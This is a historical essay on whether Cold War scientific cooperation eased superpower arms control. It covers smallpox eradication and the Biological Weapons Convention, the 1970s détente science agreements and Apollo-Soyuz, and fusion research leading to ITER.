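Polio research had brought American and Soviet scientists closer. In 1956 the Soviet virologist Mikhail Chumakov visited Albert Sabin's laboratory in Cincinnati, and the two became friends. Sabin, who could not find enough unvaccinated Americans to test his new vaccine, sent virus samples to Moscow. The Defense Department warned that the Soviets could turn the samples into weapons, but the State Department allowed the shipment. By the end of 1960 Chumakov had organised the vaccination of more than 90 million Soviet children. The collaboration did not change either government's position on weapons.

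### The treaty beside the campaign

| Year | Smallpox | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Zhdanov proposes eradication | |
| 1965 | Johnson backs it | |
| 1967 | Intensified campaign begins | |
| 1969 | | Britain drafts a separate ban; Nixon renounces the weapons |
| 1971 | | Moscow accepts a separate ban, then expands its own programme |
| 1972 | | BWC opens for signature |
| 1975 | | BWC enters into force |
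| 1977 | Last natural case, in Somalia | |
| 1980 | WHO declares eradication | |

The smallpox campaign began early enough to have influenced the treaty, but nothing in the record connects the two. Manela, who used WHO and American government papers on smallpox, describes no link between the health officials and the arms negotiators. The treaty grew out of a British effort to separate biological weapons from chemical ones. Diplomats had long discussed them together, which made agreement harder because armies valued chemical weapons more. Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons first and presented a draft treaty in July 1969.

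On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, considers several explanations. The reviewer finds it more plausible that defence planners worried about hostile, poorer countries using biological weapons, which were cheap, as a "poor man's atomic bomb" to offset America's nuclear arsenal. On this view a ban protected an American advantage, and Nixon gave up little, since the United States could answer a biological attack with other weapons. Regis points to a 1968 accident in which an Army test in Utah killed 3,000 sheep, but that was a nerve gas test. Fear of starting a worldwide plague is not convincing either, because nothing in the American arsenal spread from person to person.

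The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty for almost two years, arguing that it might speed up the chemical arms race. According to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, Moscow suddenly reversed its position on 30 March 1971 and proposed a ban of its own. American and Soviet diplomats then negotiated a text and, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, presented identical drafts on 5 August. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. A US-Soviet agreement on health research followed that year.

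The two governments had removed the strictest parts of the British draft, a ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspection (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). In the test ban talks Moscow had never offered more than three inspections a year, and by July 1963 it had withdrawn that offer. It had now made the concession that the West wanted, and the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, suggests that other governments were perhaps so grateful that they did not press the points on which the Soviets were likely to weaken the text. The United States had also already renounced everything it was giving up.

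Inspection would have been difficult anyway. Satellites could count missile launchers for the ABM Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed six weeks later, but a vaccine plant looks much like a biological weapons plant from above. The equipment inside may also be the same, and the BWC allows work on dangerous microbes for protective purposes, so an inspector would have to judge what the work was for. Under the BWC, a government that suspected a violation could only consult other governments or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

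### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months after agreeing the Convention's text, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. By Leitenberg's count, the programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It became by far the largest biological weapons programme in history. The West learned of a Soviet smallpox weapon in 1992, when Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official of the programme who now calls himself Ken Alibek, defected to the United States. He told the CIA that the Soviet Union had developed and stockpiled smallpox as a strategic weapon during the Cold War. Manela accepts that this work went on while Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate the disease.

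Scientists had encouraged the expansion. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, with the leading role. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics. Ovchinnikov seems to have decided that only the military would pay for it to catch up, and he probably told the leadership that the Americans would use the new genetics for weapons. A remark attributed to him, possibly apocryphal, is that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov was the main advocate within the military, where the General Staff made the final decision.

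Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector from the programme, was sure that Ovchinnikov could not have made his proposal without the support of senior academicians, including Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences. Pasechnik was inferring this, as he had not seen the proposal. If he was right, Keldysh argued for nuclear restraint in the late 1960s and soon afterwards helped to start an illegal weapons programme. The Pugwash case depends on academicians having influence with Soviet leaders, which they did, but they could use it to promote weapons as well as to limit them.

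From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological work. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent was telling the Soviets that the United States had secretly kept its biological weapons. The National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception had no effect on the Soviet decision to break the treaty. Still, the episode shows that an honest renunciation does little to reassure a rival who cannot check it. Nixon had ended the American programme, but Soviet scientists could still argue that the Americans were ahead.

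In 1979 anthrax killed people downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the BWC gave them no right to visit the site. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Pasechnik fled to Britain in October 1989, more than seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

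Even then the Soviet leadership kept lying. Internal Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the foreign ministry proposed exchanging a little information with the Americans in January 1990, then dropped the idea a day after the defence minister objected. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Gorbachev, whom scientists rightly credit with the large nuclear cuts of those years, also denied the programme to American and British leaders, although Leitenberg says he certainly knew of it.

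President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to let the Americans and British into its military laboratories, but talks on how to do it collapsed in 1996, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main sites were still closed to outsiders. Cooperation worked better at the civilian sites. The United States and European countries paid to convert them to peaceful research, and the foreign scientists who visited as a result were satisfied that weapons work there had stopped. This is better evidence that scientific cooperation improved security than anything in the smallpox campaign, but it came after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when its scientists badly needed the money.

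### What kind of trust the campaign produced

Henderson was right to trust Venediktov about vaccine, because the vaccine arrived. But Venediktov could not speak for the General Staff, and the Soviet state was so secretive that foreigners could not infer one department's good faith from another's. An American official who had taken the smallpox campaign as a sign that the Soviet Union would comply with the BWC would have been badly wrong. There is no evidence that anyone in Washington reasoned this way, and the treaty's lack of inspections has other explanations. The campaign therefore cannot be blamed for the treaty's weakness, though it also did nothing to prevent the Soviet violation.

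Advocates of cooperation with China have drawn a more modest lesson. *Smallpox Eradication*, a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers what American and Chinese officials can learn from the campaign. It attributes success to the WHO's role as a go-between, each superpower's own interest in eradication, and health experts' freedom to work without much political interference. Manela's view is similar, but he adds that the WHO could take the credit, which neither superpower would have conceded to the other.

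This reading fits the evidence well. Both countries spent money on vaccinating people against a disease they no longer had, both were competing for the goodwill of poorer countries, and each had something the other lacked. It also fits the failures, since neither side did much for the other's project as long as malaria was American and smallpox was Soviet. The campaign survived the wars in Vietnam and Bangladesh, so it did not depend on a thaw, although Khrushchev's opening to the West made Zhdanov's proposal possible.

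But the conditions that protected the campaign also kept it from affecting anything else. Manela thinks it worked partly because leaders approved it and then paid little attention. That left mid-level officials free to do the work, but it also gave them no occasion to talk to a president or a general secretary about arms control. They were an epistemic community in Haas's sense, but the knowledge and policy they shared were about smallpox. CSIS leaves the Soviet weapons programme out of its account, which makes the two governments' interests appear to overlap more than they did. The governments agreed on ending natural smallpox infection but not on preventing the use of smallpox as a weapon. By making vaccination unnecessary, the campaign eventually left most of the world more vulnerable to such a weapon.

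### The last stocks

Eradication left the question of what to do with the virus in laboratory freezers. In a 1975 survey, 74 laboratories reported having samples. In 1978 an accident at the University of Birmingham, in England, infected two people and killed one, and in 1980 the WHO's assembly urged countries to destroy their stocks or send them to a few approved centres. The WHO could not check whether they did, and Tucker says in *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* that the whole consolidation rested on good faith. Since 1983 only two sites have had permission to keep the virus, initially the CDC in Atlanta and the Moscow institute that had been its partner in the campaign. In 1994 Russia moved its collection, without first getting the WHO's approval, to Vector, a Siberian laboratory that Alibek had named as a place where the weapons work was done.

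A WHO committee recommended in 1990 that both collections be destroyed by the end of 1993. The date was postponed because scientists wanted to record the virus's genetic sequence, and later postponed again to June 1999. By then Alibek's account had made the United States fear that Russia or other countries had hidden stocks, and it asked for research on better vaccines and drugs instead of destruction. The assembly agreed to three years of research. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, it extended the research with no end date.

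People who want to keep the stocks argue that the danger comes from undeclared samples, and that destroying the known ones would end useful research and give a false sense of security. Their opponents reply that any laboratory can have an accident or a disloyal employee, and that a total ban would make it easier to punish anyone who kept the virus. Neither side has an answer to the verification problem that the BWC's drafters could not solve. Even if Russia and the United States burned their collections in front of witnesses, nobody could prove that a scientist had not taken a vial years before. Tucker thinks that only surprise inspections anywhere in the world could give real confidence, and that neither country would accept them.

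The dispute is now somewhat less urgent, but it has not ended. According to a WHO report quoted in People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, members of the WHO's executive board asked in early 2024 for regular inspections of the two repositories to continue, and noted that many countries had used smallpox vaccines and drugs against mpox, a related disease. Both countries still held the virus in August 2026, when Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, reported the discovery of samples that had been overlooked despite the WHO's rules and forty years of good faith.

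## The détente science agreements and Apollo-Soyuz, 1972 to 1982

The smallpox campaign worked partly because leaders approved it and then left it alone. By contrast, presidents and general secretaries launched the science programmes of détente publicly, because both governments wanted people to see relations improving. At summits between May 1972 and July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed eleven agreements on cooperation in science and technology. The four signed in Moscow in 1972 covered the environment, medicine and public health, space, and science and technology in general. The Washington summit of 1973 added agriculture, transport, the oceans and the peaceful use of atomic energy. The Moscow summit of 1974 added energy, housing and construction, and research on an artificial heart.

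Scientists from the two countries had been visiting each other's laboratories since the late 1950s, under limits on the number and length of visits. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the aim of the new agreements as moving from getting acquainted to solving problems together.

### What the agreements were for

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and from 1973 also secretary of state, had mainly political reasons for the agreements. He told a Senate committee in September 1974 that the Soviet Union had previously had no tangible reason to cooperate and had faced no penalty for aggression (*Department of State Bulletin*, 1974). He argued that if it gained from many ties with the West at once, it would know what it stood to lose by returning to confrontation. Joint work in "seemingly apolitical fields" such as medical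 research would add to these "incentives for restraint". Nixon had similarly told Congress on 1 June 1972 that the agreements would give both sides a growing "vested interest" in good relations.

Kissinger's reasoning resembles Mitrany's functionalism, but Mitrany expected cooperation to change habits, while Kissinger expected Soviet leaders to go on calculating as before, with one more thing to lose.

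Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the accords "were not politically significant", although they would show that two industrial powers had interests in common. He recalled that the biggest problem in preparing them was the rivalry between the White House and the departments over who would get the credit. Shortly before the 1972 summit, he advised Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that, apart from the commercial matters, Nixon would probably not want to spend much time on any of them with the Soviet leaders.

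### The week in Moscow

The science agreements were ready before Nixon left Washington, but the arms agreements were not. The ABM Treaty needed a little more work, and the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on missile launchers that set the first limits on offensive nuclear weapons, needed much more. The State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a once-secret account by the department's historians, describes the bargaining in detail.

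Nixon landed in Moscow on 22 May 1972 and talked alone with Brezhnev. At the first full meeting the next morning, he proposed signing the finished agreements in turn and announcing them day by day, which would suit the newspapers. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, remarked that space, trade and the environment were easier to settle than strategic arms, which involved national security. The two sides signed the environmental and medical agreements that day.

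That afternoon and evening, Nixon and Brezhnev tried to settle the missile questions themselves. The ABM Treaty had one open point, the distance between each side's two defence sites. Brezhnev agreed to 1,500 kilometres, unaware that negotiators in Helsinki had already compromised on 1,300. He also seemed to accept a freeze on the size of missiles and silos, which Washington had proposed months before. Kissinger advised Nixon against it because it might stop the United States from putting multiple warheads on its missiles. At 1.15 the next morning the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, handed Kissinger papers that withdrew Brezhnev's concessions.

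On Wednesday 24 May the two sides signed the agreements on space and on science and technology. That evening the three Soviet leaders took Nixon to a country house and berated him in turn about Vietnam. On Thursday the two sides signed the navies' agreement on preventing incidents at sea, while Kissinger and Gromyko were still haggling over how many old missiles the Soviet Union must retire as it added submarines. They stopped early on Friday with two points open. Later that morning the Soviets gave way on both, but insisted on signing that evening. The Helsinki delegations finished the text on their way to Moscow, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed a version with mistakes, which they replaced in private the next day.

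The signing ceremonies for the science agreements had no visible effect on the missile talks, which ran into trouble within hours of the first ceremony. The talks succeeded because both leaders had already decided to reach an agreement that week. The State Department's historians wrote that the summit would have failed without an arms agreement, a claim nobody made about the environmental agreement.

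### Which came first

Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, dates the agreement on how to approach limiting strategic arms to May 1971, the settlement on access to Berlin to September, and the announcement of the summit to October. Brezhnev did not write to propose preparing several minor agreements for signature until January 1972. Kissinger recalled that the White House used the approaching summit to push the two bureaucracies to finish them. American agencies had been exploring joint projects since 1970, but the summit gave those projects a deadline, a ceremony and the president's endorsement.

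Both governments had reasons unrelated to science to want a summit. Nixon faced an election in November 1972. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that Moscow was at least as eager, because of Nixon's opening to China and because its generals thought arms limits would give them time to catch up technologically. Soviet leaders went ahead with the summit even after Nixon mined Haiphong harbour, in North Vietnam, two weeks before his arrival. The science agreements therefore had the same political cause as the arms agreements, and were also a product of the summit itself.

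The later summits allow a rough check on whether the science helped.

| Summit | New science agreements | Strategic arms |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow, May 1972 | 4 | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement |
| Washington, June 1973 | 4 | Stalemate on offensive weapons |
| Moscow, June–July 1974 | 3 | Stalemate on offensive weapons; ABM sites cut from two to one each; underground tests limited to 150 kilotons |
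| Vladivostok, November 1974 | 0 | Outline of a second treaty on offensive weapons (SALT II) |
| Helsinki, July–August 1975 | 0 | No progress |
| Vienna, June 1979 | 0 | SALT II signed |

After 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union took their main steps on offensive weapons at summits that produced no science agreements, not at the two that produced seven in total. Six summits are too few to prove much, and goodwill from the early ones may have lasted until Vladivostok. The State Department's historians, however, credit the breakthrough there to Kissinger's preparatory trip and to Brezhnev's wish to start well with a new president, Gerald Ford.

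### The joint flight

The space agreement led to the best-known joint project of the period. On 17 July 1975 an Apollo spacecraft carrying three Americans docked in orbit with a Soyuz carrying two Soviet cosmonauts, and the crews visited each other over two days.

Engineers had started on Apollo-Soyuz before the summit. In November 1971 they met in Moscow, where the Soviets presented a design for a universal docking system and the Americans proposed a docking module, a small chamber that would fit between the two craft. In April 1972 they agreed on how to manage the project, which according to NASA cleared the way for putting it on the summit's agenda. The Americans accepted a Soviet request to use a Soyuz instead of a space station, which would have been more complicated. A *Wall Street Journal* headline from May 1972 suggested a motive for each side, reading in part "Soviets Need the Technology,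 NASA Needs the Money." Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, a history of the project, lists the article among its references.

The two spacecraft could not dock without modification. Earlier docking systems had a probe on one craft and a socket on the other, so the engineers designed a mechanism with matching halves, either of which could take the active role. The difference in cabin air was a harder problem. Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz normally held ordinary air at full pressure. A cosmonaut who went straight across would have risked the bends. The docking module served as an airlock, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz to about two-thirds of normal to shorten the wait in the airlock. The two teams had to exchange drawings, test data and flight plans and learn each other's languages. They did not have to explain their rockets,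 including the one that launched Soyuz, which was descended from the R-7 missile that had carried Sputnik.

GAO cited Apollo-Soyuz as proof that Americans and Soviets could overcome the confusion and delay that slowed other joint work. It was also the only one of the programmes with substantial dedicated funding. Its practical purpose was to let either country rescue the other's crews, but GAO noted that the new docking system would not fit the next American spacecraft, the Space Shuttle.

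There is no evidence that any arms negotiator drew on the Apollo-Soyuz flight. Ford and Brezhnev met in Helsinki less than two weeks after the docking and made no progress on strategic weapons. They were stuck on whether the limits should cover the Soviet Backfire bomber and American cruise missiles, which the joint engineering work could not resolve. The flight showed that Soviet engineers would explain their designs to Americans when lives on both sides depended on it, but there was no comparable need to open missile factories.

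### What the projects produced

The science and technology agreement produced little at first. GAO found that by December 1973 scientists had held only nine project meetings under it, at least five of them about the same two projects. The information exchanged had been of little technical benefit to the United States. Officials had still not settled funding, translation and visitors' travel costs, which they should have done in the first eighteen months. GAO accepted that the Soviet Union might gain more know-how than the United States, and thought that political reasons might justify this.

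Ten years of work under that agreement did not produce a clear verdict either. *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, Carey's review of the main evaluation, by Catherine Ailes and Arthur Pardee, found that the results could be judged favorably or unfavorably. The oceans agreement also had mixed effects. It helped a joint study of ocean currents called POLYMODE, but Soviet scientists had joined an American-led deep-sea drilling project before the agreement existed, according to material collected by the Congressional Research Service (1977). Under the environmental agreement, teams from both countries studied clusters of earthquakes beneath a reservoir in Soviet Tajikistan.

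The best evidence from these years that environmental science affected diplomacy comes from a European effort that neither superpower started. *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions* (2016), a New York University summary of work by the historian Rachel Rothschild, describes how Norwegian scientists and officials worried about acid rain persuaded the Soviet bloc to join a pollution-monitoring programme that began in 1977. The Soviets had objected to revealing the locations of their power plants and to hosting monitoring stations. Norway then used these contacts to win Soviet support for United Nations negotiations, which led to a 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution.

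Scientists moved first and governments followed, much as Mitrany hoped in his theory of functionalism. But both the cooperation and the treaty were about air pollution. According to the summary, such work helped détente between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the conclusion it quotes from Rothschild is about "détente among European countries". As with the Antarctic Treaty, cooperation on a subject produced rules for that subject.

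### The cuts

The incentives Kissinger could offer Moscow were shrinking before relations broke down. Trade was meant to be the largest, but in December 1974 Congress made normal tariffs conditional on freer emigration for Soviet Jews. Moscow then abandoned its agreement to settle its wartime debts, which depended on those tariffs. Defenders of Kissinger's policy can fairly say that it was never fully tried. Scientific cooperation remained, but it was too small an incentive to deter the Soviet government from invading Afghanistan.

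Even scientific cooperation was in some difficulty. *Soviet-U.S. Bilateral Agreements* (Horelick 1978), a June memorandum for the director of central intelligence, reported that Washington was offering to extend the oceans agreement for only 180 days and would not grant three years until the Soviets performed better. Some American scientists were also refusing to receive Soviet visitors, to protest the imprisonment of dissidents and the denial of exit visas.

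After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, this reluctance became policy, and President Carter put off most new exchanges. Soon afterwards the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov, its most famous critic, to the city of Gorky. In February 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars and workshops with its Soviet counterpart, and it did not resume them until 1985. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the academies' own history, reports that individual visits continued because the Academy left those to each scientist's conscience. These visits fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 by the early 1980s. The history attributes the fall to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the visits, so it was not simply a punishment.

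Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, and Washington blamed Moscow. President Reagan announced that the United States would not renew the expiring agreements on energy and on science and technology. The two governments had renewed the space agreement for five years in May 1977, and the United States let it lapse too in May 1982.

### The charge of leaking technology

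Some American officials, mainly in the Defense Department, thought the exchanges should end whatever happened in Poland. They argued that the Soviet Union was using every available means to gain a military edge, and that it made little sense to invite its engineers into American laboratories. The government refused visas or restricted what Soviet visitors could see, and the FBI watched them more openly. American hosts complained that they were losing a chance to learn about unknown Soviet research in order to protect work they had already published.

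In 1982 a National Academy panel under Dale Corson of Cornell University examined the charge. It agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired much technology with military uses, and that Moscow had sometimes told exchange visitors to collect information outside their stated fields. But it found that universities and open scientific contact accounted for an insignificant part of the loss. The Academy ran exchanges itself and so had an interest in that finding, but more than 25 evaluations by government bodies and others in the 1970s and early 1980s also broadly agreed that little had leaked.

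They said this was because the two countries had hardly cooperated in areas of military significance. This answers the Pentagon's complaint and also explains why the programmes contributed so little to arms control. Officials had chosen subjects that would teach a rival nothing dangerous, so the participants gained none of the knowledge that a weapons negotiator needed.

The academies' history defends the exchanges on other grounds. They let Americans follow Soviet science in years of heavy secrecy, and the best projects were narrow ones where the two sides were about equally good. It also says that cooperation "undoubtedly contributed" to the Soviet Union's collapse by showing Soviet officials how far their system had fallen behind. This last claim is plausible but very hard to check. *The Way to the Rubicon* (Yungblud, 2022) is more cautious, finding that the treaties of 1972 to 1974 set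 the terms of competition between the two societies but did not guarantee that they would grow alike.

### The limits that lasted

The arms agreements survived the end of détente better than the science agreements did. The ABM Treaty stayed in force. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated a replacement. They promised to observe the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, which the Senate had not approved. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II, and the Senate never approved it. At the end of May 1982, a week after the space agreement lapsed, Reagan said that the United States would do nothing to undercut the existing strategic arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

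Kissinger had expected scientific cooperation to give Moscow a stake in good relations and so help protect the rest of détente. In practice, governments cut science first because this showed anger and did them almost no harm, while abandoning a missile limit would have meant facing more missiles.

In 1985 the State Department's historians judged the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea the longest lasting and most useful of the minor agreements. American and Soviet naval officers had negotiated it almost entirely by themselves, to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other at close range. The Soviets wanted exact minimum distances, while the Americans preferred general wording about prudence. A joint commission met every year to review the agreement. Unlike the cancer researchers and ocean scientists, the naval officers were cooperating on a military danger that both sides faced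 daily.

When the American academy suspended its seminars over Sakharov, it similarly exempted a new series of private arms control talks with Soviet scientists, which it considered too important to stop. The first full meeting took place in January 1982, a month after martial law began in Poland.

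## Fusion research from Harwell to ITER, 1956 to the present

Fusion cooperation survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan better than most joint scientific programmes. Soviet and Western researchers began comparing results in the late 1950s and were still meeting in the early 1980s, and Russia and the United States are now helping to build the ITER reactor. Because this cooperation continued through so many changes in relations, its history can be compared with that of arms control over the same period.

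Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, into heavier ones. It powers the sun and gives the hydrogen bomb much of its force. Controlled fusion means releasing the same energy slowly enough to run a power station. The fuel has to reach about 100 million °C, and at that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. Contact with a solid wall would cool the plasma at once, so most designs hold it in place with magnetic fields.

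### From bomb material to open science

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union kept fusion research secret because they first wanted it for weapons. Each deuterium-tritium reaction releases a fast neutron, and neutrons can turn uranium into plutonium. *History of Fusion* (Chuyanov, 2009), a talk by a physicist who had worked in the Soviet programme, compares the heat that fission and fusion reactors produce for each neutron available to make plutonium. A fission reactor produces about 200 million electronvolts (a unit for the energy of single particles), and a fusion reactor would produce about 17.5 million. If a reactor's cost rises with its power, fusion plutonium would be roughly ten times cheaper.

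Neither superpower wanted to be second to achieve controlled fusion. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) reports that an announcement by President Perón of Argentina hurried both governments into official programmes in 1951. Perón said his country had already succeeded, which it had not. Secret Soviet reports used "goo" for plasma and "altitude" for temperature. One prominent theorist lost his job because he knew somebody who had emigrated.

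On 26 April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear programme, described Soviet fusion research to about 300 physicists at Harwell, Britain's main nuclear research centre. He had come with Khrushchev on the first visit by Soviet leaders to the West. ITER, the international reactor project that eventually grew out of these contacts, recounts the lecture in *60 years ago*. It was surprising that Kurchatov discussed the research at all, but he revealed little that his audience had not discovered independently, since the Soviets had built similar devices and run into similar puzzles.

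Chuyanov explains why Kurchatov was able to persuade Khrushchev to allow the lecture. By 1956 the Soviet Union had other ways of making plutonium, so the military had lost interest in fusion. Fusion had also turned out to be much harder than expected, and Kurchatov thought all countries needed to work together on it. Chuyanov adds that success would provide an energy source for all humanity. Kurchatov may well have believed that, but Khrushchev would hardly have agreed to the lecture if fusion had still seemed likely to provide cheap bombs.

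Some American officials suspected a trick to make naive physicists give away secrets. All three governments opened their work more than two years later, at a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in September 1958. Even then, as Hof (2025) points out in *Fusion divided*, they declassified only magnetic methods. Research on the other main approach, which uses lasers or particle beams to compress the fuel, stayed secret because it was too close to the physics of the hydrogen bomb. The open papers showed that the three countries had spent years duplicating one another's work and that none of them was near a reactor.

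Edward Teller told the Geneva conference it was wonderful that fusion physicists could now work together freely. Experts on detecting nuclear tests had left the city only weeks before, and Teller opposed the test ban they were trying to make possible. He evidently saw no contradiction in sharing plasma physics with the Soviets while distrusting them about nuclear weapons.

Allies found cooperation difficult too. In 1958 CERN, the European physics laboratory, proposed a joint study of fusion with Euratom, the atomic energy community of six continental countries. Britain, which was ahead in fusion and opposed Euratom, resisted. The study group exchanged reports for a while but did not set up a common programme, and Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford.

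### The T-3 measurement

Results were poor everywhere for the next ten years. Britain had already announced in January 1958 that its ZETA machine had reached a temperature of several million degrees. Newspapers promised limitless fuel, but the director of Harwell soon had to publish a retraction.

In 1968 Lev Artsimovich, the Soviet fusion director, told a conference in Novosibirsk that a machine called T-3 had heated electrons to more than 10 million degrees and held the plasma for 10 to 20 thousandths of a second. The leading American machine, at Princeton, had never passed one million degrees or one thousandth of a second. T-3 was a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which a strong magnetic field and a current through the plasma itself keep the plasma off the walls. Western physicists found the claim hard to believe, and after ZETA they had good reason to be wary of announcements about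 temperature.

Artsimovich invited a team from Culham to check the plasma temperature he had announced. In 1969 the team took its own equipment to Moscow, and Chuyanov went to Culham in exchange. The British used a new technique called Thomson scattering, in which electrons in the plasma scatter light from a laser beam. The electrons' motion shifts the colour of the light, so a hotter plasma produces a wider spread of colours. The measurement confirmed Artsimovich's claim. Chuyanov remembers a temperature almost twice the one announced, though Shafranov and colleagues say only that it was of the order of one thousand electronvolts, or about 12 million degrees. By 1985 France, the United States, West Germany, Britain and Japan had tokamaks running.

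The British visit was an unusually clear case of one Cold War rival checking another's claim. The visitors used their own instruments, so the worry about tampering that had troubled Western delegates at Geneva in 1958 did not arise. Accepting the result required confidence in the British team's laser measurements, but not trust in Artsimovich. His invitation was also some evidence for his claim, since he would have been foolish to offer it if he knew his results were false.

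Artsimovich wanted the visitors to see everything relevant because their confirmation was worth more to him than his own word, whereas governments under inspection usually have something to protect. His claim also concerned only one machine in one building. If Moscow declared 1,000 missiles, visitors could count them, but visiting the declared sites could not rule out another missile elsewhere. This problem would have been worst for biological weapons inspectors. The T-3 method carries over to arms control where the question is what a particular object is or does, such as the size of a declared explosion, and where the host gains from being believed.

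### INTOR and the last item at Geneva

The T-3 visit did not require a treaty. Governments became involved later, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the atomic energy agreement at their Washington summit in 1973. On its website, ITER describes the fusion part of the agreement as an attempt to formalize scattered exchanges, and says both leaders saw it as a way to ease tension.

Five years later Soviet, American, European and Japanese scientists began work on INTOR, the International Tokamak Reactor, a joint study of a machine larger than any of them wanted to pay for alone. National teams met two to four times a year in Vienna, at the headquarters of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The study was loosely organised, and participants recalled that it eventually stopped making progress. It never became a full engineering design. It continued until 1987, when ITER absorbed it, through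 the Afghan war and the collapse of arms talks at the end of 1983. In those years the Soviet and American governments concluded no new agreement limiting nuclear weapons, which suggests that regular contact between scientists was not enough to bring one about.

*Evgeny Velikhov* (Petrov, 2015) is an ITER interview with the man who had led Soviet fusion research since 1973. Velikhov recalled INTOR as a product of a thaw under Brezhnev and said that relations cooled again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Western governments began discussing a fusion project without the Soviet Union at their Versailles summit in 1982, but the talks stalled. After Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, Velikhov suggested that he propose cooperation on fusion during his first visit to President Mitterrand of France. Shortly before the trip, Velikhov tried the idea on Michael Roberts, an American fusion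 official, in Vienna. Roberts was certain that nothing would come of it, but Mitterrand took it up at once.

Velikhov could go straight to Gorbachev because they had known each other since their student days. ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna* openly describes the Soviet motives. Gorbachev needed relief from the tension and expense of the Cold War, and fusion was a field without military implications in which Soviet scientists could meet anyone as equals. Velikhov admitted that he had noticed during INTOR that foreign interest helped his programme at home, and had made use of it.

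Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva from 19 to 21 November 1985. In the thirteenth and last point of their joint statement, they called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. William Martin, then a senior official on Reagan's National Security Council staff, later called it the only tangible product of the summit.

The project had nearly failed in Washington. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and his assistant secretary Richard Perle both opposed it, and Perle bluntly asked Velikhov why the Americans needed Soviet fusion. Other officials feared that it would give Moscow the secrets of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. Charles Newstead, a State Department physicist, recalled shouting matches, one of which he ended by pointing out that his opponents, unlike him, had no doctorate in physics. The arguments took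 place in the White House Situation Room, the only place officials considered secure enough for the subject.

Newstead's argument was stronger. Magnetic fusion research had been open for 27 years, the Soviets had invented the leading design, and the weapons-related branch of the field remained secret. The objections had a little merit, because engineers who learn to build the powerful magnets and microwave sources that a big tokamak needs can use them for other things. But the Soviets were also good at building this equipment, and Russia now supplies ITER with gyrotrons, the microwave tubes that heat the plasma.

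### Fusion and the INF Treaty

The same leaders signed the INF Treaty two years after Geneva, but cooperation on fusion does not appear to have helped bring it about. American and Soviet negotiators had resumed talks on nuclear weapons in March 1985, months before Velikhov's proposal. The Geneva statement also mentioned the idea of an interim INF agreement, several points before the one on fusion. The leaders adopted both aims in the same document, so neither can have led to the other.

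At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep nuclear cuts but failed over missile defence. They also confirmed the fusion project there and brought in Japan and Euratom, whose representatives joined the American and Soviet ones in choosing the name ITER the following March. Progress on the reactor did not rescue the missile talks. The INF Treaty became possible in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to Reagan's missile shield, and fusion research had no bearing on that decision. Even ITER's own histories contain no claim of a connection, although the organisation has every reason to make the project sound important.

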